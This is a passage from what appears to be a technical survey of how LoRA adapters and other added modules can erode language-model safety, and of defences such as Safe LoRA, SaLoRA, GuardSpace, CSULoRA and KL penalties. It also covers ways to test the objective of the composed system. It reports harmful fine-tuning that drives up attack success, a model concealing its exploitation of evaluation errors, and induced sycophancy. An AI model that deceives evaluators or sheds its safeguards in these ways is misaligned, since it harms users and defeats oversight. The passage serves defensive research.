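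Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain the result with a simplified linear model of the old and new tasks. Let $\Theta$ be the matrix that solves the old task. Its intrinsic dimension is high when the task depends on many directions of similar strength:

$$\text{intdim}(\Theta) = \frac{\lVert\Theta\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\Theta\rVert_2^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared strengths of all the directions, and the denominator is the squared strength of the strongest one. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the adapter's rank exceeds what the new task needs. If the two tasks use separate directions and the rank is high enough for the new task, then under some further conditions the error on the old task after LoRA training is at most about

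$$C\,\frac{\Delta}{\text{intdim}(\Theta)}$$

where $C$ is the error of a model that always outputs zero. With one rank too many and an intrinsic dimension of 118.5, the bound is less than 1% of $C$. If the intrinsic dimension is 1.2, it is 83%. Full fine-tuning leaves an error of at least $C$ in this model, because small amounts of noise in the new data lead training to erase the old solution.

LoRA may work well here because reasoning draws on many directions and refusal on few. Consistent with this explanation, LoRA gave no good compromise between safety and usefulness in a small model trained only to follow instructions, a skill that probably has a lower intrinsic dimension than reasoning.

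An adapter can add safe behaviour to a frozen model, but freezing does not make safe behaviour permanent. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, found that freezing the parameters most critical to a model's safety gave only limited protection against later fine-tuning.

### A new objective or an old disposition

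When an adapter makes a model misbehave, it may have created an objective that the base model lacked, or it may have brought out a disposition that was already there. The second explanation is plausible because language models learn to predict text written by many kinds of people, including malicious ones.

The adapter might push activations in a direction that the frozen layers already associate with malicious characters, or it might supply a pattern they have never produced. Either way, the later layers respond to the altered activations, so the composed system behaves differently, and a patient who asks for medical advice gets the same harmful answer. If such choices consistently bring about a new result, the system's objective has changed, whether the tendency came from the frozen layers or the adapter.

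The origin matters because removing the adapter would leave a latent disposition in the base model, where a prompt or another adapter could bring it out again. The table lists experiments that could distinguish the two readings.

| Experiment | Expected if the disposition was latent | Expected if the adapter created it |
|---|---|---|
| Push the original model's activations in a suspected direction | The misbehaviour appears | It does not appear |
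| Keep activations out of that direction during training | Little or no misbehaviour develops | It develops anyway |
| Change what the base model learned in its original training | Susceptibility changes | Susceptibility stays much the same |

Results from the first kind of experiment mostly favour a latent disposition. Drake and Eberstadt built a direction for malicious behaviour from the original instruction-following model, without using any misaligned fine-tuned model. Adding it to the original model's activations raised the rate of misaligned answers to 11.5%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a rate of up to 45.4% after a similar intervention on a smaller model, using a set of directions shared by four unrelated subjects.

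But the direction that fine-tuning produces may differ from the one that was there before. Drake and Eberstadt also measured a direction in models that LoRA training on insecure code had made misaligned. When they added it to the original instruction-following model at the same strength, none of 800 answers was misaligned. It did affect the base model from before instruction training, where 6.3% of answers to a separate set of questions were misaligned, compared with 3.4% for a random direction. They suggest that the direction contains elements specific to the fine-tuned model that do not represent malice in the original.

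Removing directions also gave mixed results. In a model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing the malicious direction built from that model cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, but removing the direction built from the original model did not reduce them. The original model therefore contains a direction that can cause misbehaviour, but this fine-tuned model's misaligned answers did not depend on it.

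Blocking a direction during training has had mixed results. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, keeping the shared directions out of the activations throughout training reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, but removing the same directions from the weight updates instead left it at 26.6%. Drake and Eberstadt steered activations away from the malicious direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and misalignment rose from about 19% to 28%. The two activation methods differ, since one removes a set of directions and the other pushes against a single one. Still, the increase suggests that training can produce misalignment in another way when one direction is blocked.

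Evidence about the base model's original training is also divided. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models pretrained on different material about AI, some of it selected to describe AI behaving well, and reports that narrow harmful training made all four misaligned. This is evidence against the idea that the disposition comes mainly from stories about dangerous AI, but all four could still have learned about malicious people from other text.

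Askin and colleagues had more control over this in an artificial language, where they designated one of two valid answers as misaligned. They trained small models from scratch, varied how often the original training data contained the misaligned answer, and then taught every model to avoid it. Later, narrow training on one topic led the models to give that answer on other topics again. For the hardest task, raising the misaligned answer's share of the original data from 32.5% to 100% increased this spread from about 7% to 15%. For the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15% and 18%. What a model learned early can therefore affect how far a later change spreads, but not in every task.

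Bringing out a latent disposition also takes suitable training. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) identified internal features whose activation made models more or less misaligned, and found human-written documents associated with those features. Training on the documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. The form or phrasing of the examples therefore matters as well as their subject.

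Another possibility is that fine-tuning makes a model forget its safety training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) points out that harmful answers may already have been probable before that training, so forgetting it would expose them. Drake and Eberstadt found that forgetting was not enough to cause misalignment in their models. Training on secure and insecure code moved all their instruction-following models back towards the earlier base model by similar amounts, but only LoRA training on insecure code made them noticeably misaligned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that training may also damage the model's ability to keep different characters distinct, in which case some of the misbehaviour would reflect confusion.

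Both readings can be partly right about the same adapter. Llama could not have been disposed to exploit the 52 errors in the fictional study before reading about them, so that information came from the adapters. But it may already have tended to play a described character or to give an evaluator what it wants. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a small follow-up to that experiment, found that some of the features active when the model concealed its behaviour appeared only after training, while others were existing language patterns that training had strengthened.

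## Limiting what new modules can change

Freezing the original weights guarantees that engineers can restore the earlier system by removing or switching off the new modules. The restored system computes its old function, so it has its old policy and objective, whatever the new modules did while running. But this rollback also removes the new skill. To keep both the skill and the old behaviour, engineers have to restrict what the new modules can change.

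### Conditions for rollback

Rollback is simplest when engineers store the new modules separately. If they merged an adapter into the base weights, they can subtract it, but rounding may leave a small error. For example, if a computer stores three significant digits, adding an update of 4.56 to a weight of 0.123 gives 4.683, which it rounds to 4.68. Subtracting 4.56 then gives 0.12 instead of the original 0.123. Keeping a copy of the original weights avoids this error.

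Some methods also alter the base weights before training starts. *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of LoRA whose adapter does not start at zero. To keep the model's initial behaviour unchanged, the method subtracts the adapter's starting contribution from the frozen matrix $W$. Deleting the trained adapter therefore leaves the reduced matrix, not $W$. The system keeps the original model and computes the reduced matrix each time it loads, which requires saving the adapter's starting values and doubles the adapter's storage. The original model can then be restored by loading it without the subtraction.

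Engineers must also restore everything else that affects the old computation, including the router, the output layer, any masks and the running averages in normalisation layers. Latent-LoRA's router, for example, updates a shared estimate of spread after every task, so engineers would need the old estimate as well as the old adapters.

Even a complete rollback restores only the system. It does not undo actions the composed system has already taken, such as sending an email or spending money. The restored system computes the same function as before, but if the composed system wrote notes to an outside memory, the restored system may read them as input and act on them.

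### Fixed routers and small updates

A fixed router limits when a new module can act. For example, a rule outside the network might switch on a medical adapter only for requests from a hospital's software. All other requests go to the frozen model and get the same answers as before. The rule does not limit what the adapter does with the hospital's requests, and it protects other users only if the system identifies the source correctly. The rule also has to stay fixed as engineers add more modules, whereas a statistical router like Latent-LoRA's changes.

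Engineers can instead limit the size of an update. If a layer receives $z$ and training adds $\Delta W$ to its frozen matrix, the output changes by at most

$$\lVert \Delta W z\rVert \le \lVert \Delta W\rVert_2\,\lVert z\rVert$$

where $\lVert \Delta W\rVert_2$ is the update's largest singular value. A limit on this number bounds how far the layer's output can move, but a choice between two options depends on the difference between their scores, which may be tiny. Take a layer that scores two options and receives the input $(1, 1)$:

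| | Weights for option A | Weights for option B | Scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (3.00, 2.01) | (3.00, 2.00) | 5.01 and 5.00 | A |
| Update | (0, −0.01) | (0, +0.01) | −0.01 and +0.01 | |
| After | (3.00, 2.00) | (3.00, 2.01) | 5.00 and 5.01 | B |

The update is less than 0.3% of the size of the matrix, yet it reverses the choice. If no score moves by more than $\epsilon$, the choice is guaranteed to stay the same only if the best option leads by more than $2\epsilon$. Even a close decision can have large consequences, because a language model produces one token at a time and a switch between the first word of a refusal and the first word of an answer can change the whole response.

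The direction of an update matters as well as its size. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, measure safe behaviour by the average log-probability that a model gives to the desired responses. If the original model is optimal by this measure, a small change $\Delta\theta$ to its weights lowers it by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$$

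The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly the model's probabilities respond to a change in each direction. If $F$ is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, the penalty for a step of 0.1 is 0.5 in the first direction and 0.00005 in the second. A limit based only on step size would either allow both steps or forbid both.

### Projecting updates away from sensitive directions

A projection removes the part of an update that lies in chosen directions. Let the columns of $U$ be those directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Then

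$$\Delta W' = (I - UU^\top)\,\Delta W \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Delta W' = \Delta W\,(I - UU^\top)$$

The first version prevents the update from changing the layer's output along the chosen directions, and the second prevents the update from responding to inputs along those directions.

The second version can repair the braking example, in which a rank-one update made a vehicle ignore obstacles. Suppose engineers want to preserve the vehicle's response to $(2, 1)$, an input with stronger evidence for an obstacle than for a clear road. After projection, the update adds $(0, 0)$ to the output on that input, so the vehicle brakes as before. On $(1, 0)$, the projected update adds $(-0.2, 0.2)$. The output is $(0.8, 0.2)$, and the vehicle still brakes because the first number is larger. But if further training makes the update five times stronger, the output on $(1, 0)$ becomes $(0, 1)$ and the vehicle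 drives on, even though its response to $(2, 1)$ is unchanged. The projection guarantees unchanged outputs only for the sampled input and its multiples.

Springer and colleagues argue that a projection chosen at the start may stop being effective as training continues. They study fine-tuning on harmless data, where the first updates are nearly at right angles to the sensitive directions. The curvature of the new task's loss can then bend the training path towards those directions. Under their conditions, movement into the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the damage grows at least as fast as the fourth power. Early in training, doubling the training time would therefore multiply the minimum damage by about 16.

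A projection applied at every step keeps the weights from moving in the original sensitive directions, but those directions may change as the model does. The evidence for this theory is weaker for adapters than for full fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues calculated how much updates to two small language models overlapped with sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the overlap mostly separated the datasets that badly damaged safety from those that did less harm, but with LoRA it did not.

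### From Safe LoRA to SaLoRA

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces an early projection method for language models that requires no safety data. The method subtracts the weights of a base model from those of its safety-trained chat version, layer by layer, to get an alignment matrix $V$. After ordinary LoRA training, it compares each layer's update with its projection onto the directions of $V$. If the two are too dissimilar, it replaces the update with the projection, on the hypothesis that departures from these directions cause the damage.

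An exact projection would not block the update $-V$, which would turn the chat model back into the base model, because $-V$ lies entirely within the directions of $V$. In practice, Hsu and colleagues use a faster formula, $VV^\top/\lVert V\rVert_F$, which also rescales the update. If $V$ has a single direction of strength 0.1, the formula shrinks an update along that direction to a tenth of its size. Some of the method's benefit may therefore come from making updates smaller.

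Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of its responses from 1 to 5. The score rose from 1.06 to 4.66 with LoRA and stayed at 1.06 with Safe LoRA. A harder test, which unlike the first included a useful skill to preserve, mixed 100 harmful examples with 1,000 dialogues to summarise. LoRA raised the summary score from 34% to 50.7% and harmfulness to 2.63. Safe LoRA kept the summary score at 49.8% and reduced harmfulness to 1.30 by projecting only about 11% of the layers.

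SaLoRA instead keeps the adapter away from directions linked to safety. Li and colleagues run about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses through the original model and find the 32 strongest directions, $U$, in each layer's output. They then multiply the adapter's contribution by the fixed matrix $I - UU^\top$, which removes any component along those directions. The layer's output along them can still change, because adapters in earlier layers can alter the layer's input.

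The table shows the share of unsafe responses to harmful prompts after training on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, at rank 32.

| Model | Before training | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 0.0% | 31.7% | 14.5% | 4.4% |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | 0.0% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct-8B | 1.4% | 8.7% | 6.7% | 1.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.8% | 71.7% | 66.7% | 36.5% |

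After separate training on common-sense questions, Llama-2-chat-7B averaged 62.3% accuracy with SaLoRA and 60.5% with LoRA, so the restriction did not reduce accuracy there. This result depended on starting the adapter from directions relevant to the new task. With ordinary LoRA starting values, SaLoRA learned less than LoRA. The harmful test prompts also came from the same collection as those used to build the projection, which makes the safety test easier.

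Li and colleagues chose to protect these directions after training simple classifiers on the original model's activations to recognise harmful prompts paired with safe replies. On LoRA-trained models, the classifiers' accuracy fell by more than 10% at each layer. By contrast, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning leaves the internal representation of safety in place but disrupts the way later computation turns it into a refusal. The drop in accuracy does not establish that the representation was damaged, since the same information may have moved to directions that the old classifiers do not use. But if the damage lies in how the model uses the representation, preserving the representation will not be enough to preserve refusals.

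### Null spaces and corrections after training

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, restrict what an adapter can respond to. Their method, GuardSpace, collects the inputs $X$ that reach each layer when the original model reads harmful prompts. It then builds a projection $P$ onto the null space of these inputs, which consists of the directions at right angles to all of them. Since $PX = 0$, the trained layer satisfies

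$$(W' + BAP)\,X = W'X$$

however large $A$ and $B$ become. If every adapted layer has its own projection, the sampled activations stay the same throughout the network. Springer and colleagues' argument about curved training paths does not affect this result, because it holds for any values of $A$ and $B$. But it covers only the sampled inputs. Adding more varied prompts also leaves the adapter fewer directions to work with, and if the sample spans every direction, the adapter can do nothing.

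The adapter starts from the parts of the original weights that contribute least on harmful prompts. As in SaLoRA, the base matrix is reduced to compensate, so deleting the adapter does not restore the old model.

Zhang and colleagues trained three models on GSM8K mathematics problems, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. Each cell shows the share of unsafe responses, followed by mathematics accuracy.

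| Model | Before training | LoRA | Safe LoRA | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2.4%, 13.8% | 56.0%, 23.8% | 36.0%, 23.6% | 3.6%, 28.0% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 4.8%, 49.0% | 30.0%, 66.4% | 10.4%, 50.4% | 3.2%, 65.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 2.0%, 77.2% | 50.0%, 69.8% | 6.0%, 77.0% | 2.8%, 70.2% |

The projection accounts for most of the safety benefit. Unsafe responses from Llama-2 rose to 52.0% without it, but to 5.2% when only the special starting values were removed. Sampling more prompts also reduced unsafe responses. Zhang and colleagues found that 24.8% of responses were unsafe with 120 prompts, compared with about 4% to 6% with more than 220.

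A correction published in May 2026 works on finished adapters. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, compute the same alignment matrix $V$ as Safe LoRA and find its main input and output directions. They divide each update into four blocks, according to whether its input side and its output side lie within those directions. The block that lies within both stays unchanged. The method multiplies each other block $b$ by

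$$\gamma_b = \frac{1}{1 + E_b/E_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad E_{\text{ref}} = E_{\text{inside}} + 0.05\,E_{\text{total}}$$

where $E$ is the sum of a block's squared entries. Suppose the inside block has $E = 4$ and the others have 1, 1 and 4. Then $E_{\text{ref}} = 4.5$, and the method keeps 82% of each small block and 53% of the large one. Even an update that lies entirely in one outside block keeps about 5% of its size. The method therefore weakens suspicious changes without excluding them, and it shares Safe LoRA's gap because it preserves changes that run backwards along $V$.

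The researchers trained two models on 1,000 unsafe examples and 19,000 harmless examples of following detailed instructions. They counted an attack as successful if the response to a harmful request contained no recognised refusal phrase. This test does not measure how harmful the response was.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B: attacks that succeed | Llama-3.2-3B: instruction score | Gemma-3-4B: attacks that succeed | Gemma-3-4B: instruction score |
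|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| LoRA | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| SaLoRA | 40.6% | 81.6% | 54.6% | 85.0% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

CSULoRA did best on safety in both models, but in Llama it kept only about 60% of the improvement in following instructions. The older methods did much worse here than in some of their original tests. SaLoRA's main safety test had used harmless training data. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues built SaLoRA's projection from only 64 safety examples and ran Safe LoRA with a default threshold, which worked well for Gemma but not at all for Llama. A projection method's success on one model and dataset is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

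### Whether safety has its own directions

Projection works best if safety depends on directions that useful learning does not need. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on five Llama and Qwen models. They trained the models on either mathematics or harmful responses, then kept only the part of each update that lay in the main alignment directions. That part increased mathematical skill after mathematics training and harmfulness after harmful training, in both cases more than the part in random directions did. Any update in the alignment directions seems to have a strong effect.

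The researchers then trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples and removed the alignment directions from the update. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematical skill. The main directions of updates from harmful training often overlapped more with those from useful training than with those from alignment. In the models' activations, harmful prompts sometimes overlapped more with mathematics prompts than with other harmful prompts.

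These findings apply most directly to Safe LoRA and CSULoRA, which both derive their directions from the difference between a base model and its aligned version. If an update along those directions can increase harmfulness, restricting updates to them does not ensure safety. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues accept that their directions are only a proxy and describe CSULoRA as a practical correction without a formal guarantee. An imperfect proxy may still remove much more harm than skill. In their results, the Gemma model lost no skill, although the Llama model showed the trade-off that Ponkshe and colleagues would expect.

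Ponkshe and colleagues name SaLoRA among the methods their work challenges, but SaLoRA and GuardSpace both derive their directions from activations on harmful prompts, so only the comparison of activations applies closely to them. Zhang and colleagues could reply that GuardSpace does not need directions unique to safety, because it makes the adapter inactive on the sampled harmful inputs whatever else those directions do. Overlap would then reduce skill on useful inputs. This loss was small in their mathematics tests, but a new task that closely resembles the harmful prompts could be harder to learn.

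### Penalising changes in behaviour

A behavioural penalty avoids the search for safety directions by comparing the old and new models' responses. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a chosen set of prompts. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

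The part in square brackets is the KL divergence from the old model to the new one, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the old weights are frozen, switching off the adapter gives the old model's probabilities, so computing the penalty doesn't require storing a second model.

The penalty discourages large average changes on the chosen prompts, but a small change can still reverse a choice. If the old model prefers one of two answers by 51% to 49% and the new model swaps those percentages, the divergence is only 0.0008. An average can also hide rare changes. A reversal from 99% to 1% has a divergence of about 4.5, but if it happens on one prompt in a thousand, it adds only 0.0045 to the average.

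Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested the penalty on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA. To see whether a defence blocks only unwanted generalisation, they tried to teach the model a narrow bad habit without making it broadly misaligned. When the model was trained on bad medical advice, 19.8% of its answers to general questions were misaligned without the penalty and 1.6% with it. But the penalty also reduced misaligned answers to medical questions, which the model was meant to learn, from 51.7% to 35.8%.

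The penalty blocked some harmless learning. In an artificial arithmetic task that changed the meanings of the operators, accuracy reached 30% to 38% without the penalty and at most 1% with it. The model still learned to answer questions in Faroese, and its accuracy there was slightly higher with the penalty. Kaczér and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a little further training without the penalty let misalignment spread again.

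Mixing safe examples into the training data gave a better compromise. The researchers chose examples to which previously misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did, excluded refusals, and mixed them in at a rate of 5%. After training on bad medical advice, 1.5% of the model's general answers and 52.4% of its medical answers were misaligned. This method limits behaviour only through the examples and does not bound how much training can change the model.

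### Seven methods compared

The choice of prompts for the penalty may explain why another comparison favoured it. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, compared seven ways of learning a skill while preserving alignment:

- mixing in alignment examples, with or without extra weight;
- a KL penalty on alignment prompts;
- a penalty on changes in activations on those prompts;
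- removing the part of each task gradient that lies along the alignment gradient;
- Safe LoRA;
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses;
- O-LoRA, with separate adapters for alignment and the new task.

They first trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, again aiming to confine the harmful behavior to medicine, and gave each method about 300 alignment examples. Simply mixing these into the training data did not preserve general alignment. Giving them more weight did, but the model then learned less of the medical task. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best compromises, although neither removed the trade-off. Safe LoRA did worse than most of the other methods, and O-LoRA did so poorly that they left it out of their graphs.

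Kaczér and colleagues applied the penalty to the training prompts, where it directly opposes what the model is meant to learn. Azarbal and colleagues applied it to separate alignment prompts, which leaves the model freer to change on the task. Springer and colleagues' theory also supports using separate prompts. In their model, the loss of safe behaviour equals the KL divergence on the prompts that define that behaviour, which may differ from the divergence on the training data. The quality of the examples matters for mixing too. Some of the 300 responses were good only compared with a worse alternative, so imitating them could teach the wrong behaviour.

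In the second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained Gemma-2b-it on problems about greatest common divisors. Every answer that a user proposed in the training data was correct, and the assistant confirmed it. The model improved at mathematics but also became sycophantic, confirming users' wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly by itself. The alignment data were conversations that corrected false claims about capital cities. Removing the conflicting part of the gradient gave the best compromise, and penalties on KL divergence and on changes in activations also looked promising. However, results varied widely across six training runs.

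Safe LoRA also did poorly here. Azarbal and colleagues suggest that the difference between a base model and its instruction-trained version may represent refusal but not resistance to sycophancy, and that instruction training may even increase sycophancy. A projection that protects one kind of safe behaviour may therefore preserve or strengthen an unwanted behaviour.

Protection also tended to extend only to cases similar to the chosen examples. Sycophancy on greatest common divisor problems fell only when the alignment data was about greatest common divisors. In a simpler experiment, the researchers taught a model rules that linked words and positions to colours, then reversed the colours for words about positive emotions. Accuracy on all other word categories fell to zero. Adding examples for a single food word restored correct answers for that word, but the model still failed on most other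 foods.

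## Testing the objective of the composed system

Protecting one kind of behaviour often leaves others unprotected, so engineers also need to test what goals the composed system pursues. The test has to examine the choices the system makes with its new modules running.

### What a checksum and a retest miss

A checksum is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. If the checksum of the frozen weights is the same before and after training, the weights have almost certainly not changed. But this checksum does not cover the new modules or how they use the frozen part, so it would be the same whether the whole system still pursues the old objective or works against it.

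Retesting the old tasks measures behaviour, but it can miss a changed objective. If the tester supplies a task label, the test bypasses the router. Even without a label, the old and new objectives may call for the same action in most of the old tasks. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a situation non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the true one. In their example, a mouse is meant to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the corner. When the cheese is there, a mouse that only wants to reach the corner behaves perfectly.

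If scores range from 0 to 1 and a share $\alpha$ of the test situations distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, a policy that is best for the wrong goal loses at most $\alpha$ on average. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 5 of 1,000 test mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner scores at most 0.005 below a perfect one, and random variation could easily hide that gap.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training agents on situations with high regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward under the true goal. Testers could use the same kind of search to find distinguishing situations if they can score the old objective. The search can fail, since agents trained this way still sometimes learned the wrong goal.

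### A test procedure

A better test runs as follows:

1. Run the composed system as users will run it, with its router active and without any task label that it will lack in use.
2. Write down the old objective and the suspected new ones, then choose situations in which they recommend different actions.
3. Vary the stakes, meaning how much of each outcome is on offer.
4. Vary surface details, such as layout or wording, while keeping the task equally difficult.
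5. Run the same situations with the new modules switched off.
6. If the results differ, swap the modules one at a time to find which of them causes the difference.

Varying the stakes helps because one choice reveals little about what an agent values. Suppose an agent that values both deliveries and coins turns left at the junction in the successor-features example. This shows only that a delivery is worth more than one and a half coins to it. If it then prefers three coins to one delivery, a delivery is worth less than three.

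Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a small number of environments can identify an agent's reward function in this way, if the tester can design them freely. Two ambiguities remain, because rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it changes no choices, and an agent that is indifferent to everything might act in any way. The proof also assumes that the agent acts optimally, which trained networks often do not.

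Testers can change a task's surface features and add decoys to avoid mistaking a habit or a distraction for a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B on reaching a goal square in a grid. Its performance did not change significantly when they rotated, reflected or transposed the grid, or swapped the start and goal. But when they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs.

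They also built grids with two equally short paths, one of which contained a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal square in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% on identical grids without the key. A tester who saw only the 67.3% figure might conclude that the agent's goal was to collect keys, although it still usually reached the goal square.

A system that lacks skill can also appear to have a different goal. Arghal and colleagues found that the agent chose fewer optimal moves on larger and more crowded grids. Testers therefore need to check that the composed system can still achieve the old result when nothing competes with it.

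### A worked set of results

Suppose engineers have added two modules to the robot with the frozen delivery policy. An adapter helps the robot read job sheets in poor light, and a router can hand control to a coin-collecting policy. When the router is off, a fixed rule always calls the delivery policy. The table gives invented numbers of deliveries in 100 runs, all with a clear job sheet.

| Situation | Both off | Adapter only | Router only | Both on |
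|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coins | 98 | 98 | 97 | 97 |
| A worthless metal disc within reach | 98 | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| One coin within reach | 98 | 97 | 63 | 61 |
| Five coins within reach | 97 | 96 | 14 | 12 |
| Five coins, room mirrored | 97 | 97 | 12 | 13 |

With both modules on and coins within reach, the robot took the coins whenever it did not deliver the parcel.

The top row is the ordinary retest. The fall from 98 to 97 could easily be chance, so a tester who stopped there would notice nothing wrong. The row also shows that the robot can still deliver, which rules out a simple loss of skill. Deliveries drop sharply only when coins are available, and they fall further when there are more coins. The metal disc has little effect, so the robot is not just picking up any small object, and mirroring the room makes no difference.

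The columns show that the change comes from the router, since the adapter alone has almost no effect. Some changes appear only when two modules run together, so testing each module alone would miss them. This table covers every combination, but that soon becomes impractical as modules are added, since ten modules have 1,024 combinations.

These results would show that the router changed what the system brings about in situations like these, but not exactly what the robot is pursuing. It might collect anything that looks like a coin, or only real money. It might also leave the coins alone if the parcel contained urgent medicine. A stronger test for an objective would place the coins where the robot could reach them only through an action it had never practised for that purpose, such as opening a drawer.

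### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn such observations into a single number. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how well one can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a given goal. Calculating it requires the system's policy or a record of its choices, a candidate utility function $U$ that scores outcomes, and an environment in which other policies can run.

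For every level of success at the candidate goal, the method constructs the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a family of predictions that ranges from pure chance to perfect pursuit. The score is the accuracy of the best prediction, minus the accuracy of guessing at random. For a single decision among $n$ actions,

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(a\mid s) - \log\tfrac{1}{n}\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(a\mid s) \propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,s]}$$

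The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the predicted policy favours actions with high utility.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives that move a probability of 0.8. Its average log-probability is $0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 = -0.50$, compared with $\log 0.5 = -0.69$ for guessing. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options.

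A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because a negative $\beta$ predicts its behavior equally well. A new module that exactly reversed a system's objective could therefore leave the score unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a simple fix is to make the score negative when the system does worse than chance at the candidate goal.

The answer depends heavily on which candidate goals an engineer tests. In the five-coin test, the robot with both modules on delivered 12 times and took the coins 88 times. With only these two options, "deliver parcels" and "collect coins" both score 0.33, the first with a negative $\beta$. If the robot also has a third option that it never takes, returning to its charger, "collect coins" scores 0.65 and "deliver parcels" only 0.12. An engineer who tested only the delivery goal would then see little sign that the system has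 any goal.

If there is no obvious candidate for the system's goal, the method can search a class of utility functions, such as those a neural network can represent. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region in a grid world from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. The score for the true reward fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The score for the best-fitting goal found by the search stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so appeared to want only those. This goal was narrower than the one that produced the behaviour.

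The choice of outcomes to measure also matters. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly those actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. A system may also pursue something that nobody thought to measure.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and argue that a score shows only how well a chosen formal model fits the system. This is a serious objection to naming a system's one true goal. It is a weaker objection to comparing the old and composed systems using the same candidate goals and situations, although that comparison would not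 detect a change outside the list of candidates.

Another approach is to estimate how wide a range of rewards could explain a model's behavior. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) compare responses from a baseline language model and a fine-tuned version, treating each fine-tuned response as the preferred one. They describe a response $o$ by a fixed list of features $\phi(o)$, assume that its reward is $\theta^\top\phi(o)$, and calculate a probability distribution over the reward weights $\theta$. A wide distribution means that many different rewards fit the data.

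As a check, the researchers trained the baseline model on the average inferred reward. Its toxic output fell about as much as when they trained it on the reward used for the fine-tuned model. However, a narrow distribution over inferred rewards can be wrong if the objective is not a weighted sum of the chosen features. The method also treats each response as a single decision, so it is poorly suited to goals an agent pursues over many steps.

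### Reading an adapter's weights

Testers might avoid choosing situations altogether by inspecting the adapter. A study dated March 2026 reported that an adapter's weights can reveal its training objective. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made 38 LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They included:

- ten harmless adapters, trained to imitate good responses;
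- eight trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO) to prefer harmful responses;
- six trained by DPO to prefer unhelpful responses;
- ten built by inserting activation directions into the adapter matrices, without training.

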